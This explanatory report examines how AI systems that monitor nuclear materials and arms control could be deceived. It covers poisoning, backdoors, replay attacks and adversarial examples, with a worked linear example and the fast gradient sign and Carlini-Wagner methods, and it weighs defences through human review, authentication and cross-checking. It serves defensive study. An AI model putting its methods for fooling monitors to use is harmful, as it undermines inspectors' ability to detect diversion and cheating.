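# Deceiving AI systems that monitor nuclear weapons and materials, and the human-machine teams meant to catch it

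## What AI monitors in nuclear arms control, and who would want to deceive it

Verification means checking whether a state keeps its arms control or non-proliferation commitments, such as promises not to build nuclear weapons, not to test them, or to deploy no more than an agreed number. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based organisation in the United Nations family, uses measures called *safeguards* to check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian reactors and fuel plants to weapons. Euratom, a second inspectorate, does similar work inside the European Union. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions. The United States and Russia used to inspect each other's missile and bomber bases, and they still monitor each other with *national technical means*, which are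 a state's own satellites and other remote sensors.

This monitoring produces far more images, sensor readings and documents than people can easily review. An *AI monitoring system* is software that learns from data to detect, classify or flag events in these records. The *inspected side* (the party whose sites or forces are monitored) has an interest in what the software picks out, and the *inspecting side* often has to install its cameras in buildings that the inspected side owns.

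### The instruments

Nuclear material is slow and complicated to measure, so inspectors use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has touched a container since its last measurement. Good evidence that nobody has touched it saves them from measuring the material again. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that has supported IAEA safeguards since the late 1970s, gives this as the main reason for using seals and cameras. Inspectors call this unbroken evidence *continuity of knowledge*.

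In Iran, the IAEA lost track of enriched uranium it had previously checked. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported that inspectors, once back in the country, would first look for broken IAEA seals and for material missing from the stock they had checked before. The agency estimated that, before the US and Israeli attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Iran had not told the agency how much of it survived or where it was.

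A seal's condition shows whether someone has opened what it closes. Cameras record movement around it day and night in places such as spent fuel stores. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei explain in *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology* that these cameras let inspectors verify that nobody has had undeclared access to the material or misused the facility. Radiation detectors help establish what a container or pipe holds, and some work unattended between inspectors' visits. For areas outside the building, analysts use satellite images to check what a state has declared, plan visits, spot changes at known sites and look for undeclared ones.

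In 2025 the IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

The CTBTO's test-ban network combines seismic stations, which record ground motion, with underwater microphones, detectors of very low-frequency sound in the air, and stations that sample the atmosphere for radioactive traces. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, credits the network with identifying North Korea's nuclear tests, although the test-ban treaty has not entered into force.

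### Why the reviewers want help

Staff time is the bottleneck in nuclear safeguards. Euratom's inspectors in Luxembourg review thousands of hours of footage, nearly all of it uneventful. Massimo Aparo, who heads the IAEA's safeguards department, said in Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* that the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards continue to increase. Field verifications have not kept pace, falling from more than 3,000 in 2024 to nearly 3,000 in 2025. One year's dip proves little, but the agency's planners also describe a growing workload and strained budgets.

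The second source of demand is the end of New START, the last treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It entered into force in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It also required short-notice inspections at bases, regular data exchanges and notifications, and barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fact sheet *The End of New START*. Each missile and bomber had its own identifier, and each side declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START and Verification* (2011) describes.

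Verification under New START stopped well before the treaty expired. The United States and Russia halted inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, Russia refused to restart them in 2022, and President Putin suspended Russian participation in the treaty in February 2023. Russia later offered to observe the numerical limits for one more year, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the offer did not include verification. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no US reply to that offer.

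The two largest nuclear powers now have to use satellites and other remote sensors to learn much of what they once learned from declarations and visits. Software that searches images quickly could help, and some analysts have proposed cooperative satellite monitoring as a partial substitute for inspectors. But image processing cannot reveal how many warheads a missile in a silo carries, because satellite images show the silo from above and the warheads are hidden under the missile's nose cone. For three years running, the US State Department could not confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit because it had no inspectors on Russian bases. The obligation not to interfere with national technical means also lapsed with the treaty.

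### Which tools are in use

AI has moved beyond the laboratory in two tasks: sorting surveillance footage and sorting open-source information such as news and technical publications. The IAEA's *Emerging Technologies Workshop*, the report of a January 2025 meeting, lists both as areas where AI already brings gains. It also states that AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

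The best-described tool is Euratom's, built by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool cut the events for focused manual review by 98%, from 700 in a six-month period to 11. Inspectors are now rolling it out across the EU. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. No ready-made model recognises the relevant objects, and the objects and activities that matter differ from plant to plant, so the team trains a separate model for each camera and each area of interest within its view. A general vision network, already trained on other pictures, turns each image into a set of features. A small classifier then uses those features to answer one yes-or-no question, which it learns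 from examples that an inspector labels. To save the inspector's time, the software selects the images whose labels would improve the classifier most (active learning) and copies labels to similar images (label propagation).

This is a *human-machine team*, an arrangement in which AI filters or interprets data and people check, question and decide. Here the software filters 700 events and the inspector decides about 11. The 98% figure comes from the developer and measures saved labour. The Joint Research Centre also claims that the tool still spots everything that matters, but it gives no rate of missed events in its announcement. The obvious human weakness in such a team is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook what it did not flag. An inspector with automation bias would study the 11 events closely and never open the other 689.

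The IAEA is at an earlier stage than the Euratom rollout might suggest, even though IAEA staff co-wrote the paper on the tool. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), published in January, is its latest detailed statement of plans. It announces an initiative named SGAi to identify uses for AI and deploy it, with policies and governance to match. It also lists analytical tools that include machine learning among 17 top-priority capabilities for which the agency needs outside support. The agency is still identifying uses and looking for support, so it has not automated its verification. The IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026) is consistent with this, with session topics on deploying AI, overseeing AI tools over their working life, and technologies, including AI, that could undermine safeguards.

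Outsiders know less about how the agency uses AI against tampering. Wagman and Nicula-Golovei wrote in 2022 that it used commercial products with built-in AI to deal with cyberthreats and equipment tampering, but they gave no results.

### Prototypes and proposals

Prototypes outnumber these tools. Gastelum, Smith and Hamel (2019), in *Detecting Anomalies in Safeguards Surveillance Data*, tried a different approach to camera footage at Sandia. Their network learns from one camera's unlabeled footage to predict the next frame, then subtracts its prediction from the actual frame. A large difference counts as an anomaly, so nobody has to guess in advance how a state would cheat. The team put two surveillance cameras in an irradiation facility and scripted container movements over several days. The anomaly scores rose when workers lowered a container into the pool and when a crane came into view,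 but also when a strobe light flashed and reflected.

If the event of interest is a movement of nuclear material, that strobe light caused a *false alarm*, a report of an event that did not happen. A *missed detection* is a real event that the system does not report, such as a container leaving the pool in frames that the software scores as ordinary. Gastelum and colleagues set a threshold on the score. Lowering it gives the inspector more false alarms, while raising it can let a real movement go unreported. They also warned that what the network finds anomalous may not match what a safeguards inspector would.

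*FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer prototype that lets the reviewer type a description of what to look for. The toolkit is built on multimodal foundation models, which are large pretrained models that handle both text and images. The researchers processed footage overnight during a training exercise and showed the results on the last day. The audience liked the text prompts, which is encouraging for usability but is little evidence of accuracy.

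For the other kinds of data, prototypes from the US National Nuclear Security Administration's research programme give an idea of the range. NNSA (2021) described three that bear on detection:

- Text: software that draws on documents in many languages to estimate what nuclear expertise or equipment a country has or wants.
- Radiation: a neural network, under development at the University of Michigan, to pick out the neutrons that weapons-usable material gives off when a beam probes a cargo container.
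- Airborne images: a network at Los Alamos that identifies materials on the ground from their spectrum, trained on synthetic data because real examples were too few.

All three are five years old as published accounts, and all three were research at the time.

The IAEA's analysts routinely use ordinary satellite pictures, and AI seems well suited to finding changes between two pictures of one site. Yet the 2025 workshop still recommended that the agency build internal benchmarks, tests of how well a model does on safeguards imagery, before relying on a model. The January 2026 list of capabilities that need support also includes better change detection in large volumes of data. The workshop similarly treated sensor fusion, the combining of several kinds of data in one analysis, as an idea worth pursuing. In seismology, the natural task for AI is to tell a small explosion from an earthquake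 or a mine blast, but that work falls to the CTBTO, so the IAEA's statements do not cover it.

All of these monitoring tasks produce plenty of data but hardly any examples of the events the AI is meant to detect. *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) summarises two days of talks in which researchers repeatedly described this problem. Cameras have recorded very few states diverting material, for example. A developer can therefore count false alarms fairly well, since normal operation supplies them every day, but has to use staged or synthetic examples to estimate missed detections, the error that matters most to an inspectorate.

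### Ways to deceive the system

A deceiver can interfere at several points between the event and the inspector's decision. An *evasion attack* changes the input so that a trained model misreads it, and the changed input is called an *adversarial example*. A state might cover a missile launcher with a pattern that leads an image classifier to label it a lorry, even though a person would recognise the launcher immediately.

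*Poisoning* comes earlier and corrupts the data from which the model learns. The Euratom tool illustrates the risk, because its model learns from one camera's footage and the plant's operator has considerable control over what happens in front of that camera. If an operator moved containers in an unusual but innocent way during the training period, an inspector might reasonably label the movement as irrelevant, and the model would later treat the same movement made for an illicit purpose as irrelevant too. Label propagation could spread the mistake to similar images. This is an inference from the tool's design, not from any reported case. A *backdoor* is a hidden trigger planted by poisoning, such as a mark on a container that makes the model ignore any picture in which it appears.

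In a *replay attack*, someone sends old, normal-looking recordings in place of live data. For example, they might send last month's footage of a quiet fuel pool while a crane is at work. Gastelum and colleagues included playback loops in their list of scenarios to test and asked their audience how long a realistic loop would be. Replays are hard to catch with a network trained to recognize normal footage, because the replayed footage is itself normal.

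The established answer to replay is *authentication*, which means confirming that equipment and data are genuine and unaltered. If a camera adds a cryptographic signature and a time to each picture, the inspectorate can check that the picture came from that camera at that time, but the signature doesn't show whether the scene was staged.

### What the adversary controls, and what it wants

Spam filters and bank fraud detectors also face people who want to fool them, but nuclear monitoring is unusual in how much the adversary legitimately controls. The inspected side may host the sensor, supply its electricity and set the lighting. It also decides what moves through the hall and when. Outdoors, it can arrange a scene for a satellite whose passes it can predict.

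It may also know when inspectors will come, and the value of that knowledge can be worked out. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reproduces a calculation by the physicist Ivan Oelrich about New START. Suppose Russia had put extra warheads on a share $c$ of its missiles and lied about it in the data exchange. If each inspection examines one missile, chosen at random, the chance that at least one of $n$ inspections catches the lie is

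$$1-(1-c)^n$$

If 10% of missiles are in violation, ten inspections have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. If 20% are in violation, the chance rises to about 89%. Few governments would want to run that risk of being caught.

The result rests on two assumptions. The first is that the inspected side can't predict which missile the inspectors will pick. A state that knows can make sure that one complies, and the chance of detection falls to zero. The IAEA's January 2026 list includes tools for planning random inspections. The second assumption is that looking at a violating missile always reveals the violation. Human inspectors did the looking under New START. If an AI monitoring system did it instead and caught a violation only half the time, the chance of detection over ten looks would drop from 65% to about 40%. More looks could make up the difference, but only if the misses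 are accidental. An adversary who knows how to make the system miss can do so for exactly the missiles that are in violation, and then a hundred looks are no better than ten. This is the main reason accuracy on ordinary data is such a poor guide to performance against a cheat.

It is less clear how much the inspected side would know about the model. An inspectorate would presumably keep the details secret, but an operator sees which events lead to questions from inspectors, and over some years that amounts to a test of the system.

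A deceiver may want to hide a real activity or to provoke a false alarm or accusation. Hiding is the more familiar aim, and it requires the activity to go undetected long enough for the material or missile to be moved. A state could provoke a false alarm or accusation against a rival to wreck an agreement or justify an attack. It could also provoke false alarms at its own plant. Enough of them would tire the reviewers, discredit the software and perhaps persuade the inspectorate to raise the alarm threshold, which would make it easier to hide something later. False alarms are even more dangerous in missile early warning, because people may have only minutes to recognise that the alarm is false.

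The second aim also brings in third parties, who can plant false material in open sources without access to the site. The IAEA's workshop report warns of disinformation on an unprecedented scale from generative AI, including faked images, video, audio and text, and the Stimson Center sees AI as opening new pathways for evasion and falsification. A forged set of photographs from a supposed secret plant could come from a neighbouring state, an exile group or a teenage prankster, and software that sorts open sources for relevance would rank it highly because it looks relevant.

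Insiders are harder to classify because they can work for anyone. A plant employee may help to steal material without the state's knowledge. Other possible insiders include contractors who service the cameras and people at the inspectorate or a supplier who label the training images. The IAEA is seeking support for ways to quickly detect and deal with breaches of its unattended equipment, including breaches that new technology makes possible. It has also begun a research project on the computer security of AI in the nuclear sector, and Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities* mentions data manipulation among the risks. But that project concerns AI that helps to run and protect nuclear plants, where the operator and the defender are on the same side.

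## Four views on what should guard against deception

An inspectorate can guard against deception by relying on its reviewers, by securing the equipment and software that supply their information, by comparing many separate sources, or by refusing to let an AI finding settle any serious question. Each approach has defenders and addresses a weakness in another.

### People draw the conclusions

The experts at the IAEA's January 2025 workshop accepted that AI can make up for human limits such as poor memory. They wanted people to validate its output and keep control of the findings, because AI picks up correlations without distinguishing them from causes and cannot always show how it reached a result. Their report offers advice, not formal policy. But Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, reportedly expressed the same view that October, saying that AI helps to filter and order information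 and that inspectors draw the conclusions. The source for his remarks, Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), is a machine-written digest.

People can also use knowledge that never passes through a sensor. In November 1979 somebody mistakenly loaded a training tape into a working US nuclear command computer and set off a false alarm. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), argues that an AI combining all the early-warning sensors would almost certainly have called this a real attack, because a realistic training tape supplies the same readings as a real attack. Recognising the mistake required someone, or something, that could look outside the sensor data. Similarly, replayed pictures of a quiet fuel pool agree with one another perfectly, but an inspector who knows that the plant was due to move fuel that week will wonder why nothing moved.

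People also understand motive. Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), told the online magazine Coda Story that a preliminary launch command once went out to Russian missile units in error. One division's command post followed the procedure, but the others decided the command had to be a mistake because no rising tension had preceded it. Podvig's American example is less reassuring. A faulty computer chip repeatedly produced warnings of incoming missiles, and twice staff began to follow the attack procedure even though they suspected an error.

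The workshop experts also supported this view by arguing that AI generates patterns and does not reason. That argument weakens as models improve, and they have improved a great deal since January 2025. The 1979 example holds up better because it turned on access to outside information. It also shows that reviewers need information besides the machine's output. Lin's article describes a fully automated chain that runs from the sensors to a confident recommendation for a leader. A human formally decides but has no other information, and automation bias makes the recommendation even harder to doubt.

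### Secure the equipment, the data and the models

A Euratom inspector who studies 11 events out of 700 can apply all her knowledge of the plant to those 11. If an attack keeps a twelfth event off the list, she has no chance to apply that knowledge to it. This is the main argument for securing the steps that come before human review.

In *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, a 2022 position paper from Sandia National Laboratories, Jeremy Wendt argued for protecting models. He saw little evidence of open attacks but expected them to become common soon, and he wanted government, universities and industry to build defences before then.

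Besides evasion and poisoning, Wendt lists theft and misuse. In a *theft* attack, someone extracts information about a model's training data, sometimes including a recognisable example of each class the model has learned. An inspected side that did this to an inspectorate's model might learn what the software treats as suspicious. *Misuse* means using ordinary machine learning to do harm, for example by making deepfakes, which are synthetic images, video or audio of things that never happened.

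Wendt acknowledges that new attacks had quickly overcome most of the available defences, and that some research suggested certain attacks exploit something fundamental in modern machine learning. He is still optimistic because of what happened with cybersecurity and spam. In the early days of both, attackers frequently beat every proposed defence, yet defenders now have many techniques that prevent attacks or detect them quickly. He expects machine-learning security to develop in the same way, with defenders gradually assembling a toolkit rather than finding a single solution. If they wait until attacks are commonplace, they only lengthen the period in which attackers can succeed with impunity.

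The comparison with spam filters is a good argument for starting early, but it fits nuclear monitoring imperfectly. Spam filters improved against an enormous supply of real spam, and users reported what got through. A safeguards model might face one serious attack in ten years, and if that attack works, nobody will report it. An inspectorate could make up some of the missing experience by staging attacks on its own system. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends something similar for agreements to monitor the computing used to train AI. The parties would agree in advance on the threats to test, other teams would repeat the tests, and a trusted panel would protect the methods while releasing its conclusions and the remaining uncertainty.

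The data also need protection. Sharon Weiner, a professor of international relations at American University, told Coda Story that an intruder may want to keep a system working but feed it unreliable data. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* lists manipulated satellite imagery among the risks. Weiner also thinks the push to use AI is outpacing work on countermeasures.

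Even perfectly secure monitoring equipment can record a staged scene. Russia deploys decoys when it moves its mobile missiles, and a satellite with flawless electronics will photograph those decoys accurately.

### Make a consistent lie too expensive

A decoy that looks right in a photograph may look wrong on radar. It also lacks the guards, deliveries and maintenance crews that a real missile needs, unless the deceiver supplies those too. Cross-checking is meant to make the deceiver falsify more and more things that have to agree with one another.

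Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose satellite monitoring that both sides would actively assist. They concede that no verification regime stops every form of deception, but argue that as satellites improve and other open data accumulate, a cheat needs ever more elaborate hidden infrastructure to conceal a violation. AI would do much of the routine monitoring. Morić and Korda expect that if inspectors eventually returned, automated monitoring would let them make far fewer visits than under New START.

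When sources disagree, the inspecting side can ask for an explanation, so comparing them does not have to prove cheating by itself. Morić and Korda note that inspections rarely uncover direct violations, and regard a refusal to cooperate or clarify as a better indicator.

They cite a US State Department assessment from January 2025 as evidence that remote monitoring works. Russia had suspended its participation in New START almost two years earlier, but the department could still say with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. The assessment supports the claim that remote monitoring can detect large build-ups, but it is much weaker evidence that such monitoring can detect small violations or extra warheads.

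The test-ban network already compares different kinds of evidence. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how it applies machine learning to the combined data to distinguish earthquakes from nuclear tests. A state that muffled the ground motion from a test would still have to stop radioactive gas from escaping.

All this assumes that the sources are separate. Ten news sites that repeat one forged photograph amount to one source. Under a proposal in UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), states would prove their own compliance without a treaty, through open-source data and widely accessible monitoring tools. Analysts would have more to compare, but the same problem arises because the state under suspicion might have chosen much of it.

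### Expect the deceiver to keep the advantage

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a US policy institute, doubts that more data will solve the problem. His book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) is about war, particularly whether AI could locate another state's missiles and submarines well enough for a first strike to destroy them. He thinks AI will help those who hide them. Although Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* presents this as a fairly hopeful argument, since deterrence can hold if nobody can find all the weapons, it is much less comforting for arms control.

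The hiding side starts with better information. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, point out that a state can use data from its own operations to model its forces comprehensively, while the searching side has to build its software from data that are noisy, incomplete and possibly false. Geist and Blumenthal expect states to automate deception planning with "fog of war machines", which could combine decoys, fake signals and careful placement of real equipment. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) applies the idea to generative AI, which can create synthetic radar, heat and sound signatures for other machines to read.

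Collecting more data does not remove this disadvantage, because somebody has to decide which data to believe. Lin (2025), reviewing Geist's book in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, explains that analysts need a theory of what to ignore to make sense of unreliable data. If they derive that theory from more data, those data may be unreliable too. Software that detects fakes has a similar problem, because it learns how fakes differ from genuine examples. Geist and Blumenthal expect adversaries to limit the supply of genuine examples and even to plant signs of fakery in their own real signals.

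Geist's other argument, from computer science, is that the computing needed to tell missiles from decoys grows faster than anyone can supply it. If sensors pick up 30 objects and each could be either, there are $2^{30}$ combinations, or about a billion. More readings rule some of them out, but the software must also reconcile each new reading with the rest.

Lin notes that this result applies to the worst case. Average cases may be manageable, and approximate answers often need far less computing. The system's designers would then have to show that the worst case will never arise. That would be hard in verification, because a competent cheat would try to cause it. The approximations also depend on assumptions, and Geist and Blumenthal warn that wrong assumptions will mislead even a human-machine team.

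A deceiver may succeed by keeping the other side uncertain, without making it believe anything false. Insight Turkey's review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty* describes Geist's idea of *engineered multistability*, in which a state makes the evidence support several reasonable readings and nobody can immediately confirm or refute any of them. An inspectorate in that position would have plenty of evidence but be unable to reach a finding.

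Honest states would suffer too. Geist and Blumenthal expect that neither side could rule out that the other's openness was staged. Weiner told Coda Story about a similar trap, in which analysts have perfectly good data but cannot trust their own assessment because they assume the adversary would have faked the data.

If Geist and Blumenthal's argument is right, no government should accuse another of cheating, or warn of an attack, on the basis of an AI finding. This rule is an inference from their argument, and they do not state it themselves. The IAEA's workshop experts reach part of it through different reasoning, saying that AI cannot recommend safeguards conclusions. The worry about attack warnings predates generative AI. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes a scenario in which commanders decide on strikes after someone has fed their AI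 assistants wrong information.

In a 2023 public-radio interview, KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters...*, Geist himself said that convincing the United States and Russia that they were attacking each other "remains pretty difficult", at least for now, because of how they confirm an attack.

Allison and Herzog think that detectors probably still lead in the contest over secret weapons programmes. They define a relative advantage index,

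$$RAI(t)=P(t)-D(t)$$

where $P$ is a would-be proliferator's ability to evade detection at time $t$ and $D$ is the world's ability to detect. They set $P$ at 20 and $D$ at 50 today, which gives −30, and a negative value favours the detectors. These starting values are their own choice, meant to reflect expert consensus, so the index cannot show who is ahead. What it adds is a way to explore the pace. They assume that commercial AI raises $P$ quickly and smoothly until the technology matures, while $D$ tends to jump after a crisis, as it did when inspectors learned in 1991 how much Iraq had hidden. On those assumptions the present lead could shrink or vanish between jumps, and forecasts become less certain the further ahead they look.

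### What to fall back on

An inspectorate could combine all four approaches. At a spent fuel store, for example, the cameras would digitally sign their pictures. Software that had passed tests against staged attacks would pick out events and compare them with satellite images and declared shipments. An inspector would judge the results, and the inspectorate would ask for access before accusing anyone.

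The four views differ on what to do when part of this arrangement fails. Suppose the software flags a container leaving the pool, but the signatures on the images are valid and satellite pictures show no vehicle at the gate. Someone who relies mainly on people would give the case to an inspector who knows the plant. Someone who thinks like Wendt would first examine the camera and the model, since nobody can judge evidence from an instrument that an attacker controls. Someone following Morić and Korda would look for another source and ask the state about it. A follower of Geist would suspect that any of these could be part of the deception, and would not accuse the state until inspectors had measured the material.

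The rule drawn from Geist's work, against accusing on AI evidence, protects against false alarms and forged evidence but does very little about missed detections. If the container leaves and the software flags nothing, the reviewer has no case to consider and the rule never applies. Only a check of the equipment or a separate source could reveal the removal.

How much doubt to tolerate is partly a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley observes that neither number came from a technical expert. Each reflected a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

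The rest of the disagreement turns on questions of fact:

- Can a deceiver fool a model under field conditions, with real weather, distances and viewing angles?
- Do the technical defences hold against an attacker who knows about them and adapts?
- Are the sources independent of one another and of the inspected side?
- Do people notice the machine's mistakes, including the events it never shows them?
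- Is there time to check before somebody has to act?

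## Changing what a camera or satellite model sees

An attacker who can edit an image file can make an undefended classifier mislabel it almost every time, with changes that nobody can see. The side being inspected usually can't access the file. It can paint a roof, stick a pattern on a container or cover an aircraft, but the change has to work despite distance, weather and the camera's limits. Field trials of these physical changes have produced much weaker and more mixed results.

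### Why a tiny change can flip the answer

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. The simplest classifier, a linear one, multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive total means "container" and a negative total means "no container". Take a picture of only four pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

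$$x=(0.7,\ 0.3,\ 0.6,\ 0.4)\qquad w=(1,\ -1,\ 1,\ -1)$$

The score is $0.7-0.3+0.6-0.4=0.6$, so the classifier reports a container. To lower the score, an attacker darkens the pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights. Shifting each pixel by 0.2 gives $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.4,\ 0.6)$ and a score of −0.2, which flips the label. But 0.2 is a fifth of the brightness range, and anyone would notice the change.

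Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, which is still very small, and every weight is either 1 or −1. Positive and negative contributions mostly cancel in an ordinary picture, so this one might score 30. Image files commonly store brightness in 256 levels. If the attacker moves every pixel by one level in whichever direction lowers the score, the score falls by $10{,}000/255$, or about 39, to −9, which flips the label even though the picture looks the same.

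Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.4, because its upward and downward effects would mostly cancel. So a model can work well with a noisy camera and still fail when somebody chooses the noise. *Computer Vision* (2025), an online tutorial, gives the general argument that the effect of chosen noise on the score adds up as the picture grows, even though the largest change to any single pixel stays fixed.

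Deep networks are not linear, but over very small changes they behave roughly as if they were, and calculus supplies the weights. The *loss*, $L$, measures how wrong the model's answer is. Its gradient, $\nabla L$, lists how quickly the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The *fast gradient sign method*, which Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues published in 2014, uses only the sign of each entry:

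$$x' = x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $x'$ is the adversarial example and $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which each pixel changes. Setting $\varepsilon=1/255$ in the 10,000-pixel example gives the shift described above.

The method is fast because it takes one step, but it is also wasteful, since it changes every pixel whether or not the attack needs it. Carlini and Wagner's method searches for the smallest change that works. In simplified form, it minimises

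$$\|\delta\|^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the picture and $\|\delta\|^2$ is its size, the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. The penalty $f$ is positive as long as the model gives the right label and falls to zero once the label flips. The constant $c$ sets how much the penalty counts against the size of the change. An optimiser adjusts $\delta$ a little at a time, and the attacker tries different values of $c$ to find the smallest change that still succeeds. In the 10,000-pixel example, moving 7,651 pixels by one level is enough, so the attacker can leave the other 2,349 alone.

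Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested this attack and two others against a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. All three succeeded 100% of the time, with or without the defence.

### Uranium cylinders at Sandia

Farley, Gastelum and Shead (2022), in *Deep Deception*, applied the Carlini-Wagner attack to a model that recognised hyperboloid cooling towers, the narrow-waisted concrete towers at many power stations. They changed only the pictures, not the model. One nearly imperceptible change caused the model to miss a cooling tower, and another caused it to detect one in a picture of something else.

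They and their colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories also had pictures closer to what an inspector sees in daily work. Enrichment plants process uranium as uranium hexafluoride, which travels in standard steel cylinders. Open sources contain few photographs of these cylinders, so Gastelum, Shead and Marshall presented Limbo, a dataset of real and computer-generated cylinder images, in *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*. By 2022 Limbo included 720,000 synthetic images of four cylinder types, with varied lighting, positions and backgrounds.

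Farley and Katinas (2023), in a report also called *Deep Deception*, ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on a subset of Limbo images. A highly accurate model misclassified every image in that subset, and the human eye could not detect the changes. They also succeeded with pictures that contained more than one object of interest, and demonstrated a way to detect such attacks using the Fourier transform. Carlini and Wagner had already achieved a 100% success rate on other images, so the report mainly shows that the attack also works on pictures of nuclear equipment.

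An attacker needs either the target model or a good copy of it to calculate the gradients for this kind of attack. The attacker must also be able to change the image file before the model reads it. Anyone studying the method can meet both requirements, because Limbo's *Adversarial Images* page offers a third party's version of the attack, and the download includes the trained classifier.

A cheating plant operator would find both much harder to get. If the surveillance camera signs its pictures, the operator would have to tamper with them after the sensor captures them and before the camera signs them. Someone who had broken into the inspectorate's network might get around the signature check. But in the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues point out that such an intruder could launch more destructive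 attacks than altering pixels.

Open-source monitoring looks more exposed. A state that publishes photographs of its own plant creates the files itself, and no inspectorate signature protects them. It could alter a photograph before posting it so that sorting software ranks it as irrelevant, while a person would see an ordinary picture. This is an inference from the cooling-tower result, not a reported case. The alteration would fail if the website's resizing or compression destroyed it.

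### How much the attacker has to know

Even if an inspectorate keeps its model secret, an attacker can train a substitute, attack that, and try the resulting picture on the real model. Zhang and colleagues measured how much secrecy helps by attacking a small network that sorted everyday photographs into ten classes with 73% accuracy. They used the fast gradient sign method and varied how much information the attacker had.

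| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Every parameter of the model | 8% |
| Its training data and architecture | 10% |
| Its architecture only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Blind guessing among ten classes would score about 10%, so complete secrecy preserved very little of the model's accuracy. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. They warn that the figures will vary from model to model. A small network with 73% accuracy is also a weak stand-in for a serious monitoring system. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) compared 23 substitute-model attacks, including tests on Google's commercial image service, and found problems in how earlier studies had evaluated them, so published success rates for these attacks also need some caution.

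In *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, a poster for the CTBTO's science conference, Jingjie He (2025) of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences considers what this means for arms control satellites. The poster covers four threats: poisoning, evasion, *data inference* and *model extraction*. Data inference, which Wendt described, is the theft of information about training data. In model extraction, the attacker copies the model itself. Both would give an attacker the kinds of knowledge listed in the upper rows of the table. If Zhang and colleagues' small network is any guide, that knowledge would make evasion somewhat more effective, but an attacker could often succeed without it.

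He proposes six kinds of defence, only one of which is to make the models themselves more robust. The others are control over access to data and models, better monitoring of the satellite systems, better-informed staff, risk management that adapts, and plans for when something goes wrong. He returned to the subject in *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The article draws on research into printed patterns, stealth coatings and electromagnetic interference over Crimea, all of which act on the scene or the signal before any image file exists.

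### Printed patterns in the field

An *adversarial patch* is a pattern that an attacker optimises on a computer, prints and places in the scene. Unlike an edit to a file, it can be obvious to people, because it only needs to fool the model.

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) put patches on and around real cars to hide them from YOLOv3, a detector that scores how likely each part of an image is to contain an object. They photographed the cars from a tenth floor, about 40 m up, and from a drone at 60 m. Roof patches cut the scores of two cars from above 0.9 to about 0.32 and 0.40. Strips on the ground around a third car cut its score from 0.91 to 0.29. At the 0.5 cutoff used elsewhere in the study, the detector would have missed all three cars.

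Those attackers knew the whole model and optimised each pattern on hundreds of photographs of the place where they would use it. A foreign intelligence service would struggle to match those advantages, although the owner of a nuclear site could photograph it as often as they liked.

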